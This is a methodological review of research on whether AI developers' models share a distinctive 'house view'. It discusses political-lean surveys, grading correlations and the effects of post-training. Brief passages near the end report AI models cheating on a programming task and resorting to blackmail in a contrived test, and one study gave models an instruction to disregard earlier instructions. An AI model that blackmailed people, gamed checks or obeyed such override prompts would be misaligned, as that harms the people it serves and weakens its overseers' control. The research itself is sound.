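W would be the wrong test even with more scales. A low score is good on every failing scale, so a careful developer should rank low on all of them. But approval of existing institutions need not go with optimism about AI, so a developer could have firm house views on both subjects and rank first on one and last on the other. On the lean scales, 13 pairs of developers passed both criteria, including five on economic inequality and five on the future of humans and AI. The study therefore leaves open whether developers have distinct political house views.

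Bosnjakovic did not establish that the five options on each item run in order from less to more of the trait, or that the scores predict behaviour elsewhere. Bosnjakovic also ran each model only once, which gives no estimate of noise. On the two economic inequality scales, timeouts left only 23% to 41% of the expected answers for developers other than Meta.

### Why models are the unit of evidence

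Each two-developer comparison in the study used hundreds of answers per side, but from only three or four models. Treating those answers as independent is the same mistake as counting the six players in one of Huynh and colleagues' games separately. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake *pseudoreplication*, and treats the model as the unit of analysis when a study compares models.

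On deference to authority, Meta's average was 0.35 points above Anthropic's. This difference would be nearly seven standard errors if the roughly 525 answers on each side were independent, but it is only about two when calculated from the averages of the six models. With so few models, two standard errors is weak evidence.

With three models from Anthropic and three from Meta, a *permutation test* cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. The test assumes that developer labels mean nothing, so any three of the six models could equally well have been Anthropic's. There are 20 ways to choose those three. The test calculates the difference in means for each choice and counts how many differences are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Even if all of Anthropic's models score below all of Meta's, swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction,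 so the p-value is at least 2/20.

Bosnjakovic published individual scores for both line-ups on four scales, which allows the test to be run:

| Scale | Anthropic's models | Meta's models | Difference in means | Assignments at least as extreme | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority | 1.51, 1.54, 1.73 | 1.69, 1.89, 2.25 | 0.35 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Epistemic sycophancy | 1.32, 1.36, 1.39 | 1.48, 1.51, 1.99 | 0.30 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 |
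| False balance | 1.40, 1.41, 1.45 | 1.34, 1.44, 2.23 | 0.25 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Defensiveness about consciousness | 1.29, 1.40, 1.46 | 1.60, 1.68, 2.79 | 0.64 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 |

On two of the scales, the line-ups' scores do not overlap at all, which is the strongest result possible with six models. On false balance, almost any division of the models that puts Llama-3.1-8B on one side produces a gap as large as the one between the actual line-ups.

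Bosnjakovic acknowledges that the pooled p-values are too optimistic, and therefore relies on effect sizes and reports the individual models. Requiring a minimum effect size does not solve the problem, because one unusual model can produce a large effect. For example, Llama-3.1-8B accounts for the entire gap between Meta and Anthropic on the false-balance scale. Judging from the other differences on that scale, the gap has a d of about 0.3, well above the minimum.

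Another reply is that the models are not a sample from a larger population. Bosnjakovic describes them as the developers' deployed line-ups, and says that the results generalise to similar items but not to unseen models. Drawing on hundreds of answers is then reasonable, because a customer choosing between these exact line-ups only needs to know how they would answer other questions. But a claim about a developer's training has to cover untested models too, and the evidence for it grows mainly with the number of models tested.

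### A better analysis

A better analysis would treat models as *nested* in developers, which means that each model belongs to one developer and varies around that developer's usual level. The score of model $k$ from developer $j$ on question $i$ is then:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + d_j + m_{k(j)} + t_k + g_k + q_i + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $d_j$ is the developer's effect, $m_{k(j)}$ is the model's deviation from its developer's level, $t_k$ is the effect of its tier (small, medium or flagship), $g_k$ is the effect of its release date, $q_i$ is the effect of the question and $e_{ijk}$ is what remains. The developer effect $d_j$ includes the effects of both the base model and post-training, so this analysis can detect a signature but can't identify its cause.

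The $m$ term prevents a large number of questions from making up for a small number of models. If all models of a developer answer the same questions, the noise in the developer's average has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Kn}$$

where $K$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of questions, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $m$ and $e$. Take three models, 175 questions, $\sigma_m = 0.2$ and $\sigma_e = 0.85$. The first part is then 0.0133 and the second is 0.0014. Doubling the number of questions reduces the total by about 5%, while doubling the number of models halves it.

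Matching models by tier and release date in advance is safer than estimating the effects of both, because 18 models would give only rough estimates. Each developer would contribute, for example, a small, a medium and a flagship model from the same six months. Date matters because newer models in Bosnjakovic's study usually showed fewer failings.

Matching also changes the permutation test, which should now swap developer labels only between models of the same tier and period, because only those labels would be interchangeable if the developer made no difference. With two developers and three matched pairs, there are only $2^3 = 8$ assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value rises to 0.25. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six matched pairs (2/64 = 0.03). Some developers don't have that many comparable models, so the test may be unable to establish a difference between just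 two developers.

Testing whether developers matter at all is easier. The test statistic could be the share of variance that lies between developers. With six developers and three matched tiers, there are 518,400 distinct ways to group the models into line-ups, even if developer labels are swapped only within tiers. This test needs no more models than Bosnjakovic used, but the line-ups must match. It would also work for political leans, because it measures whether a developer's models resemble each other on each scale and does not require the same developer to rank first on all of them.

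An alternative is to compare pairs of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a regression, sharing a developer, sharing an architecture and being similar in size were each associated with higher agreement. This kind of regression separates sharing a developer from some of the other similarities that usually come with it.

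Counting pairs of models also overstates the amount of independent data. The largest of the paper's three datasets had 349 models, which form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them. A permutation test should therefore shuffle developer labels among models rather than pairs.

Models can also be related even when their labels name different developers. In the same study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues more generally that separate models are not independent, because they train on similar data and newer ones may train on synthetic text.

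### Political figures in six languages

The best-known claim about developers' ideology comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. To find political differences without asking models about their politics, they selected 3,991 politically relevant people from a database based on Wikipedia and gave each of 19 models plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, attributed to "someone", and had it rate the writer's opinion of the person from "very negative" to "very positive".

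The team did this in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), using only the languages each model supported. They treated each combination of model and language as a separate respondent, which gave 77 respondents and 257,417 usable ratings. They had GPT-4 label each person with tags such as support for environmental protection, adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos, and averaged the ratings by tag.

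Ratings differed clearly by region. Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. Russian models were more favourable to people with pro-Russian positions. When Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English, the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders higher.

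Models from the same country also differed. When prompted in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's leaned more towards the United States and Europe, and Baidu's more towards China and Russia.

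Prompt language had effects similar to those of region. Prompts in Chinese produced more favourable ratings of pro-China figures, and prompts in Russian did the same for pro-Russian figures. Prompts in English, French and Spanish gave similar results.

This makes language a confound for any comparison between developers. Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English changes both the developer and the language, and Buyl and colleagues present the result as a compound effect. The same problem is less visible in the averages by region. The paper lists Chinese and English as the supported languages for Baidu's model, and all six languages for Claude. Suppose that a Chinese prompt raises any model's rating of Chinese leaders by 12 points out of 100, and that the two models are otherwise identical. Averaged over their supported languages, Baidu's model would gain 6 points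 and Claude would gain 2, and the 4-point gap would look like a difference between developers.

Other studies found language effects of different sizes. The *Nature* study of Chinese state media in training data compared the same model's answers in Chinese and English. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, and found no difference beyond chance for questions that were not about China. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) translated its prompts into Russian, French and Chinese and found only marginal changes.

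The effect of prompt language may also vary by model. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), Baichuan's model became slightly less favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, and Mistral's assistant favoured France only when prompted in French, so a fixed correction for each language would not work. It is better to follow the design of *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gave five models the same questions in the same order in three languages and compared languages within each model. If every model is tested in the same languages, researchers can also compare developers one language at a time.

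Researchers also need to report how many answers are missing in each language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a finding that Google's Bard refused 90% of queries about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Buyl and colleagues removed 14% of responses because the model refused or its description did not match the person's Wikipedia summary. A filter like this could remove more responses from some developers and languages than from others.

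### Do the models reflect their creators?

Buyl and colleagues argue that language alone cannot explain their results, because their averages also differed by the region where a model was made. They infer that developers' design choices, including the choice of training text, matter. The regional averages are weak evidence because they mix languages, but the differences among American models, all prompted in English, cannot come from the prompt language. The inference is plausible, but it is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, and the study's design does not fully support even this weaker claim.

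The study had only one model from most developers, so it could not test whether a developer's models resemble each other. The contrast between Google and xAI is based on one experimental version of Gemini and a beta version of Grok 1.5. Meta and Mistral had two models each, but Meta's were closely related. *Correlated Errors* notes that one of them, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, builds on a text-only Llama model, and reports that this model gave the same answer as Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

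The scores may also reflect how each model uses the rating scale. Buyl and colleagues report that the German model Teuken used "very negative" unusually often, and that ratings in Arabic and Chinese were higher overall. To limit this problem, they focused on which people or tags showed the largest differences. Because each model rated its own descriptions, a difference could come from the description, the rating or both. Having several outside judges rate all the descriptions would help separate these effects.

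Tijl De Bie, who co-authored the study, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the models' positions align with what people commonly perceive as their creators' views, and that the effects may be relatively small in isolation. But nobody measured the creators' ideology. For a reader who knows each company's reputation, finding a match after seeing the results is much easier than predicting them. The grouping of Anthropic and OpenAI with xAI, for example, is not an obvious prediction. A fairer test would have people who have not seen the results rate each company's public positions, and then check whether those ratings predict the models' order.

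Even a successful prediction would not establish the cause. The *Nature* study found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training dataset overlapped substantially with state-coordinated media. UC San Diego reports that the researchers also trained a small open model further on scripted news, and that its answers were more favourable than those of the unmodified model nearly 80% of the time. A Chinese developer that uses more Chinese web text could therefore end up with a more pro-government model whatever its staff believe. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

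### Grading programming exercises

Similarities among one developer's models might be easier to find outside politics, on tasks with clearer standards. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek grade 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course. Each model worked out its own solution, compared the student's answer with it, and gave 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Average grades ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the models were stricter than the teachers, whose average was 0.73.

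Jukiewicz calculated the rank correlation between the grades of each pair of models, which shows whether they tend to mark down the same answers. All the correlations were positive, from about 0.55 to 0.89. The highest were between models from the same developer, including 0.80 to 0.89 among GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. A clustering algorithm sorted the models into six groups: GPT-5 models, most of the GPT-4 models, Gemini, DeepSeek, two Claude models, and a pair of outliers (GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku).

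Jukiewicz interprets the groups as clusters by vendor, but they only partly match vendors, because OpenAI's models fall into three groups and Anthropic's into two. Models of one generation resemble each other more clearly than models of one developer do. This could be because models released together tend to share data and methods, in which case the resemblance would not show that the developer has a lasting style.

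The pattern also concerns which answers the models mark down rather than how strictly they grade. DeepSeek's two models gave half marks to 45% and 13% of answers, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so for 51% and GPT-5 nano for 9%. In this respect, each DeepSeek model was closer to an OpenAI model than to the other DeepSeek model. Some of the paper's descriptions of the groups conflict with its counts. For example, it describes the GPT-5 models as giving mostly full marks and very few zeros, but GPT-5 gave zero to 48% of answers and full marks to 30%. Only seven of the 153 pairs of models had statistically indistinguishable grades, and in all seven the models came from different developers.

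Shared competence could explain some of the correlations. Two models that grade accurately will agree whoever made them, and two models released together are often similarly accurate. *Correlated Errors* measures agreement on wrong answers, which shared competence is less likely to explain.

Two later studies of models as judges found little or no developer effect. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested for the effect directly on Korean customer-support dialogues. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.005 higher for models from the same provider than for models from different ones, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.012. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated between providers as within the same provider. Three leading judges from different providers all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would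 have if their errors were independent.

The results are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and models. Still, a near-zero difference in kappa is hard to reconcile with a strong developer signature in judging generally. Jukiewicz's highest correlations were between models of one generation, so a sample made up mostly of such models may show a developer effect that largely disappears when the sample spans several generations.

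## Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions

A developer's models may resemble each other because of what they learned in pretraining or because the same team post-trained them. Where the base model is available, researchers can ask it and the post-trained assistant the same questions and treat the difference in their answers as the effect of post-training. This only works if the base model's answers are meaningful, which is often doubtful.

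### Getting an answer out of a base model

Given "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", a base model may well produce another survey question or the opening of a news article. Researchers therefore format the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation. *Value Drifts* appended the word "Response:" to each question when testing base models, then let the model write freely. A series of similar questions with answers filled in is a stronger cue, but it can bias the result if most of the sample answers favor one side.

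Another method is to skip the writing and compare probabilities. At the point where the answer should come, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the researcher looks at only two of them:

$$p(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{"Support"})}{P(\text{"Support"}) + P(\text{"Oppose"})}$$

This formula produces a number even when the model is unlikely to write either word. Suppose the base model gives "Support" a probability of 0.6% and "Oppose" 0.4%. The formula returns 60% support, although the model would write something else 99% of the time. Reporting the combined probability of the two words next to the ratio would reveal the problem.

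Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked models to support or oppose a series of policies, listing the two options in both orders. On every question, the base version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever option came first, so they excluded it from the comparison. Averaging over the two orders, which is sensible with an ordinary model, would have given it a score of exactly 50% on every question. It would have looked perfectly centrist, and any opinion in the post-trained version would have seemed to come from Mistral's post-training.

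Swapping the order of the options does not detect a base model that always chooses the same word. The OLMo base model that answered "no" to all 1,222 questions would probably have done so in either order. A base model that answers "Support" to everything also passes the order check, and it scores near the middle on a survey with similar numbers of liberal and conservative proposals. Researchers can detect this by including pairs of opposite proposals, such as banning assault rifles and keeping them legal, because a model that supports both is following the format.

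When models answer in free text, a base model may be wrongly scored as neutral. The judge in *Value Drifts* could label a response neutral if it avoided expressing a stance, so a base model that produces unrelated text may count as neutral. Once fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the question, supporting and opposing responses become more common, which looks like a change of opinion.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* did not score its base models. All of its training sequences began with SFT, partly because SFT teaches the model to reply with an option number, which the test requires. As a result, the study can compare post-trained models with each other but can't show how far any of them moved from its base model.

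### Placing models among American voters

Aldahoul and colleagues took 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American voters, and told each model to pretend to be a voter and reply with one word. They then used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation between respondents. This sum explains 32% of the variation and lines up with party, with strong Democrats averaging about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

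For three model families, the team tested both the base and the post-trained version. Each model answered every question ten times, five with the options in one order and five in the other, and the team scored its most common answer to each question. They repeated the test with questions from the 2024 survey. All three post-trained versions were further left than their base models on both sets of questions.

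| Model | Developer | Leftward shift, 2022 questions | Leftward shift, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 1.0 | 1.6 |

On the 2022 questions, the post-trained versions all scored around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. On the 2024 questions, they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, and strong Democrats averaged −2.53. The base models scored within about a point of voters who lean to neither party, except that Llama's base scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the partisan lean or substantially amplifies it.

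The direction of the shift is hard to dismiss because it is the same in three families and two surveys. Its size is less certain because it depends on the base models' true starting positions. The base models usually gave the same answer in both orders (agreement was above 0.85), so they did not fail in the way Mistral Nemo did, but that check would not rule out a strong tendency to answer "Support".

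The team also reports that the bases gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. They suggest that post-training organises a model's politics into a more coherent profile. This is largely a consequence of the arithmetic. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and measured inconsistency by the variance of the answers. With such codes,

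$$\text{variance} = 1 - m^2$$

where $m$ is the average answer. A model with 23 liberal and 23 conservative answers has $m = 0$ and a variance of 1. A model with 37 liberal and 9 conservative answers has $m = -0.61$ and a variance of 0.63. Any model that moves from an even mix toward one side loses variance, so the gain in coherence is mostly the leftward shift measured a second time. A near-even mix is also what a base would produce if it said "Support" to nearly everything on a balanced survey.

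Even if the leftward shift is real, it is not a house view of Meta, Alibaba or the Technology Innovation Institute, because all three developers' models moved the same way and ended up in nearly the same place. The lean also extends well beyond these families, since all 41 finished models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested as voters scored on the Democratic side. The cause could be similar instructions to raters, shared public datasets, or training on each other's output, and we can't determine which by comparing base models with assistants.

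A developer's house view would have to show up in how its models differ from the common position. The team found, for example, that xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average. But where a model falls relative to the others can depend on the role it is given. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models when it answered as a voter, but among the most conservative when the team had it vote on bills as a member of Congress.

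### Subtracting the shift that developers share

*Difference-in-differences* is a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. They take the change in the place that adopted the policy and subtract the change in places that did not, on the assumption that without the policy all of them would have changed by the same amount. Applied to developer $j$ out of $J$ developers, it gives:

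$$\text{DiD}_j = (\text{post}_j - \text{base}_j) - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{k=1}^{J}(\text{post}_k - \text{base}_k)$$

In the additive model introduced earlier, the first subtraction removes the effect of the base, $b$, because the base and the assistant share it. The second removes the effects of post-training that are common to all developers' models. The remainder is the developer's own effect, $d$, relative to the average developer, plus noise and any effect of the models' dates.

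The rise in neutral answers that *Whose Side Are You On?* reported can serve as an example. Its researchers showed models politicians' posts from X and had them choose between support, oppose, neutral and not sure, using five differently worded prompts. The table subtracts the mean rise from each developer's own rise:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Rise, in points | Rise minus the mean of 13.8 |
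|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 3.1% | 22.1% | 19.0 | +5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 0% | 11.4% | 11.4 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Alibaba) | 5.1% | 16.2% | 11.1 | −2.7 |

The remainder in the last column may be a developer's own effect, but there are several reasons not to put much weight on it.

The three figures must add up to zero, so if one developer is above the mean, another has to be below it. Llama and Qwen rose by almost the same amount, and their figures are negative only because Gemma rose by more. Comparing Gemma with the average of the other two is clearer and gives a gap of 7.8 points.

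That gap comes from six models, one base and one assistant from each developer. The study has no repeated training runs, so suppose that training a model again with different random seeds would give its share of neutral answers a standard deviation of $s = 4$ points, an invented figure. The change in one family then has a variance of $2s^2$, and the average change in the other two has a variance of $s^2$. The gap therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{3}\,s$, or 6.9 points, which is nearly as large as the gap itself.

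The study gives a hint of how much models from one developer can differ. It measured how often the five prompts produced the same answer from post-trained models of several sizes. For Gemma, agreement was 48.4% at 1 billion parameters, 64.2% at 4 billion and 49.9% at 12 billion. This is a different measure, and the models differ in size as well as by chance, but a 16-point range within one family makes it hard to conclude much from 5.2 points in one Gemma model.

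Which model's neutral answers rose the most also depends on the scale. In percentage points, Gemma's rise was the largest. In odds (the number of neutral answers for each answer of another kind), Llama's rise was the largest. It was infinite because Llama's base model gave no neutral answers, while Gemma's odds rose about 9-fold and Qwen's about 3.6-fold. Saying that all developers would have changed "by the same amount" therefore means something different on each scale, and the data don't show which scale is right.

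The choice of which answers to count also affects the comparison. In the same study, post-training raised agreement between the five prompts by 4.8 points for Llama and lowered it by 11.3 for Gemma and 2.3 for Qwen, which puts Llama 7.7 points above the mean change. When the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers, agreement rose by 3.8 points for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 7.3 for Qwen, and Llama's change equalled the mean. Much of Meta's apparent effect on consistency therefore came from differences in how often the models gave neutral or unsure answers.

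The voter scale raises a more basic problem, which is that a model's shift depends on where its base started. On the 2022 questions the average shift was −2.4, so difference-in-differences gives −1.0 for Alibaba, −0.5 for the Technology Innovation Institute and +1.4 for Meta. All three assistants ended up at about −2.75, and Llama moved less because its base started further left. The +1.4 therefore does not show that Meta's post-training pushes a model well to the right of where its competitors' would.

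The calculation goes wrong here if post-training moves a model *to* a position instead of *by* an amount. Suppose that every team's post-training takes its model to the same score $c$, wherever the base started. The change for developer $j$ is then $c - \text{base}_j$, and subtracting the mean change leaves

$$\text{DiD}_j = -(\text{base}_j - \overline{\text{base}})$$

If two teams post-train different base models to the same final score, the difference between their shifts is just the difference between the bases with its sign reversed, and it contains no information about the teams. The finished assistants' scores are then a better guide than the shifts. Researchers need to see what happens during post-training to know whether this is the case.

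### What happens inside post-training

*Value Drifts* follows a model's opinions through training. Its researchers wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts that people in 75 countries had written. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates over a topic gives $v_t(s)$, the probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$. *Drift magnitude* is the change in this probability between the start and end of a training phase:

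$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(s) - v_{\text{start}}(s)$$

*Drift time* is the fraction of the training phase that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means the probability reached that interval within the first tenth of the training steps. A low value can also mean that almost nothing changed, because a flat line is always close to its extreme, so the two measures need to be read together.

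The team fine-tuned base models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 families on each of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains instructions and responses generated by an older OpenAI model. Neither dataset is meant to teach political views, but their effects were very different. After SFT on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of being neutral on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training made three passes through the data, so the change was nearly complete before the model was a third of the way through its first pass. After SFT on Alpaca, the same base model's probability of being neutral rose by only 0.01, and its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

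The starting weights were identical, so the choice of dataset must explain the difference. The responses in the datasets differ in the same way. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the apparent neutrality was therefore a habit of declining to answer, learned from an OpenAI model. A company that picked WildChat for its realistic conversations would have acquired a house view on immigration without discussing the issue.

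The next phase was preference optimization on two public datasets, using three algorithms. PPO trains a separate model to predict which responses people prefer, then rewards the assistant for those responses and penalises it for moving far from the starting model. DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, measured against a fixed copy of the starting model. SimPO doesn't use the fixed copy, and its training signal weakens once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

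The researchers' own figures for UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, only partly support their description of the resulting change as minimal to none. The table shows how much the probability of each stance changed.

| Algorithm | Stance | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| PPO | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| PPO | Oppose | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
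| DPO | Support | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | Neutral | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| DPO | Oppose | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| SimPO | Oppose | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, nearly twice the rise in support for immigration that SFT on Alpaca produced in the Llama model. The researchers present that smaller rise as evidence that SFT shapes values. The neutral share also fell in all nine combinations of algorithm and topic, by 0.13 on average. These results are not independent, but such a consistent fall looks more like a systematic effect than noise. Calling these effects "smaller than the largest effects of SFT" would be fairer than calling them "minimal".

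The researchers think the changes were modest because the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, they made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supports a position and one that opposes it. When they marked the supporting responses as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO by 0.00. Two companies could therefore train the same model on the same preference data and still get models with different views because they used different algorithms.

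The finding that preference optimization matters little has thus been shown only for certain public datasets. A company that gives its raters guidelines for political questions will produce pairs that do differ in stance, so its preference data could matter much more.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly in tests of alignment dilemmas, refusals, unsafe responses and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution against assuming it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The tests did not cover political opinions.

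Reinforcement learning could still be important to how Gemini behaves, despite this result. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, trained the Gemini 3 Flash base on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo project. When the responses were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model kept two odd traits: doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. It did not keep them when trained on OLMo's original responses to the same prompts. If an earlier model picked up a trait through reinforcement learning, its responses could pass the trait to a later model during SFT. Comparing the later model's training stages would then attribute the trait to SFT.

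### Adding to a view or replacing it

The voter scale results left open whether post-training shifts a model by a fixed amount or moves it to a particular position. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes close to answering this because its researchers controlled both the starting point and the training data.

They selected survey questions on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They reworded some of the questions in 25 ways each and built 11 training sets from them. In the first set none of the examples gave the first group's answer, in the next 10% did, and so on up to 100%. After training, they counted the model's answers that matched each group's majority:

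$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model gives each group's answer equally often. If 70% of the training examples give the first group's answer and the model scores 0.85 (an invented figure), it has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

On questions that paraphrased the training data, all the models amplified the imbalance for all three pairs of groups. On questions the data did not cover, agreement moved in the same direction but by less, and it levelled off once the imbalance passed about 70 to 30. When the model reasoned before answering, agreement was close to the proportion in the data. This matters for comparisons between developers because a moderate imbalance in one company's examples could become a stronger lean in its model, and that lean could look weaker if researchers test the model with reasoning switched on.

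To test how much the starting point matters, the researchers made 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of SFT largely erased the differences, and agreement crossed 0.5 when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic, wherever a version had started. DPO preserved much more of the starting point. Models trained on balanced data stayed close to where they had been, and a model with an extreme lean returned to 0.5 only if the data clearly favoured the other side. For some starting points, no mixture restored balance in sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

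SFT therefore behaves more like moving a model to a particular position, while DPO behaves more like shifting it by some amount from where it started. This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that SFT quickly moves a model toward the stances in its data. It could also explain why three assistants with different bases ended up at about −2.75 on the voter scale, if their SFT data had similar leanings. In that case, difference-in-differences would be misleading for political lean, and we would learn more about the teams by comparing their finished assistants. However, these experiments trained models on narrow sets of survey answers. A real SFT dataset mostly covers other subjects, and more of the base model's lean may remain on topics the dataset rarely covers.

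Models with the same score can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. The researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Models that leaned Democratic after both training stages switched on 14% of the questions, compared with 39% for models that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Democratic only after the second. Testing the finished models without that instruction would not have shown this difference.

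### Bases that already lean

Some of an assistant's views may come from its base model rather than from post-training. Llama's base model scored −1.73 on the 2022 voter questions, which suggests that a base model can have views of its own. For cognitive biases, Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model mattered more than the instruction data.

Researchers can look for a base model's lean in its training text only when the developer has published that text. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, did so for OLMo, whose pretraining collection, Dolma, is public. For each of 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, they retrieved documents from Dolma by keyword. The search for a case on lethal injection, for example, returned 206 documents. Llama-3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against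 the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the team converted the average rating into a probability of support. They also asked each of eight models about every case 30 times, and correlated the models' support for the decisions with the support in the text.

The correlation with Dolma was 0.63 for one OLMo assistant and 0.57 for another. The models' agreement with surveyed Americans was generally much weaker. Xu and colleagues conclude that models strongly reflect the leanings of their training data.

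That conclusion rests on only 32 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. One of the eight models in the study rated the documents, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the team's own on 80 hand-labelled documents. More importantly, six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, including models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, though only OLMo's were known to have trained on exactly that collection. The most likely explanation, which the team itself suggests, is that large collections of English web text have similar leanings. If so, the correlation is evidence of something that developers share, and we can learn little from it about what makes OLMo different.

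The study also tested only post-trained models, so it does not show how much of the pattern existed before post-training. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that found post-training had a relatively small effect, and they found no significant correlation between the models' leanings and their post-training data. But the survey-opinion experiment shows that training on some questions can change answers to others, so post-training could affect a model's leanings even if they don't match the post-training data case by case. The results are compatible with those of Aldahoul and colleagues, because a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases. Outsiders could directly test how much of the pattern existed before post-training by asking OLMo's base model, which is public, about the same 32 cases.

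Experiments that train two bases on the same data give more direct evidence that bases differ. In the follow-up on Gemini, Google DeepMind measured a third trait by repeatedly telling a model that it was wrong and rating the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. After both had trained on Olmo's data, the Gemini 3 Flash base scored significantly higher than the Olmo base. The researchers take this as a sign that the pretrained models differ. One hypothesis they list is that the base learned about a "Gemini" character during pretraining and falls back on it once fine-tuning teaches the model that it is Gemini. They did not confirm this, and they think a single "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to be behind all three traits, because the traits responded differently to changes in the data.

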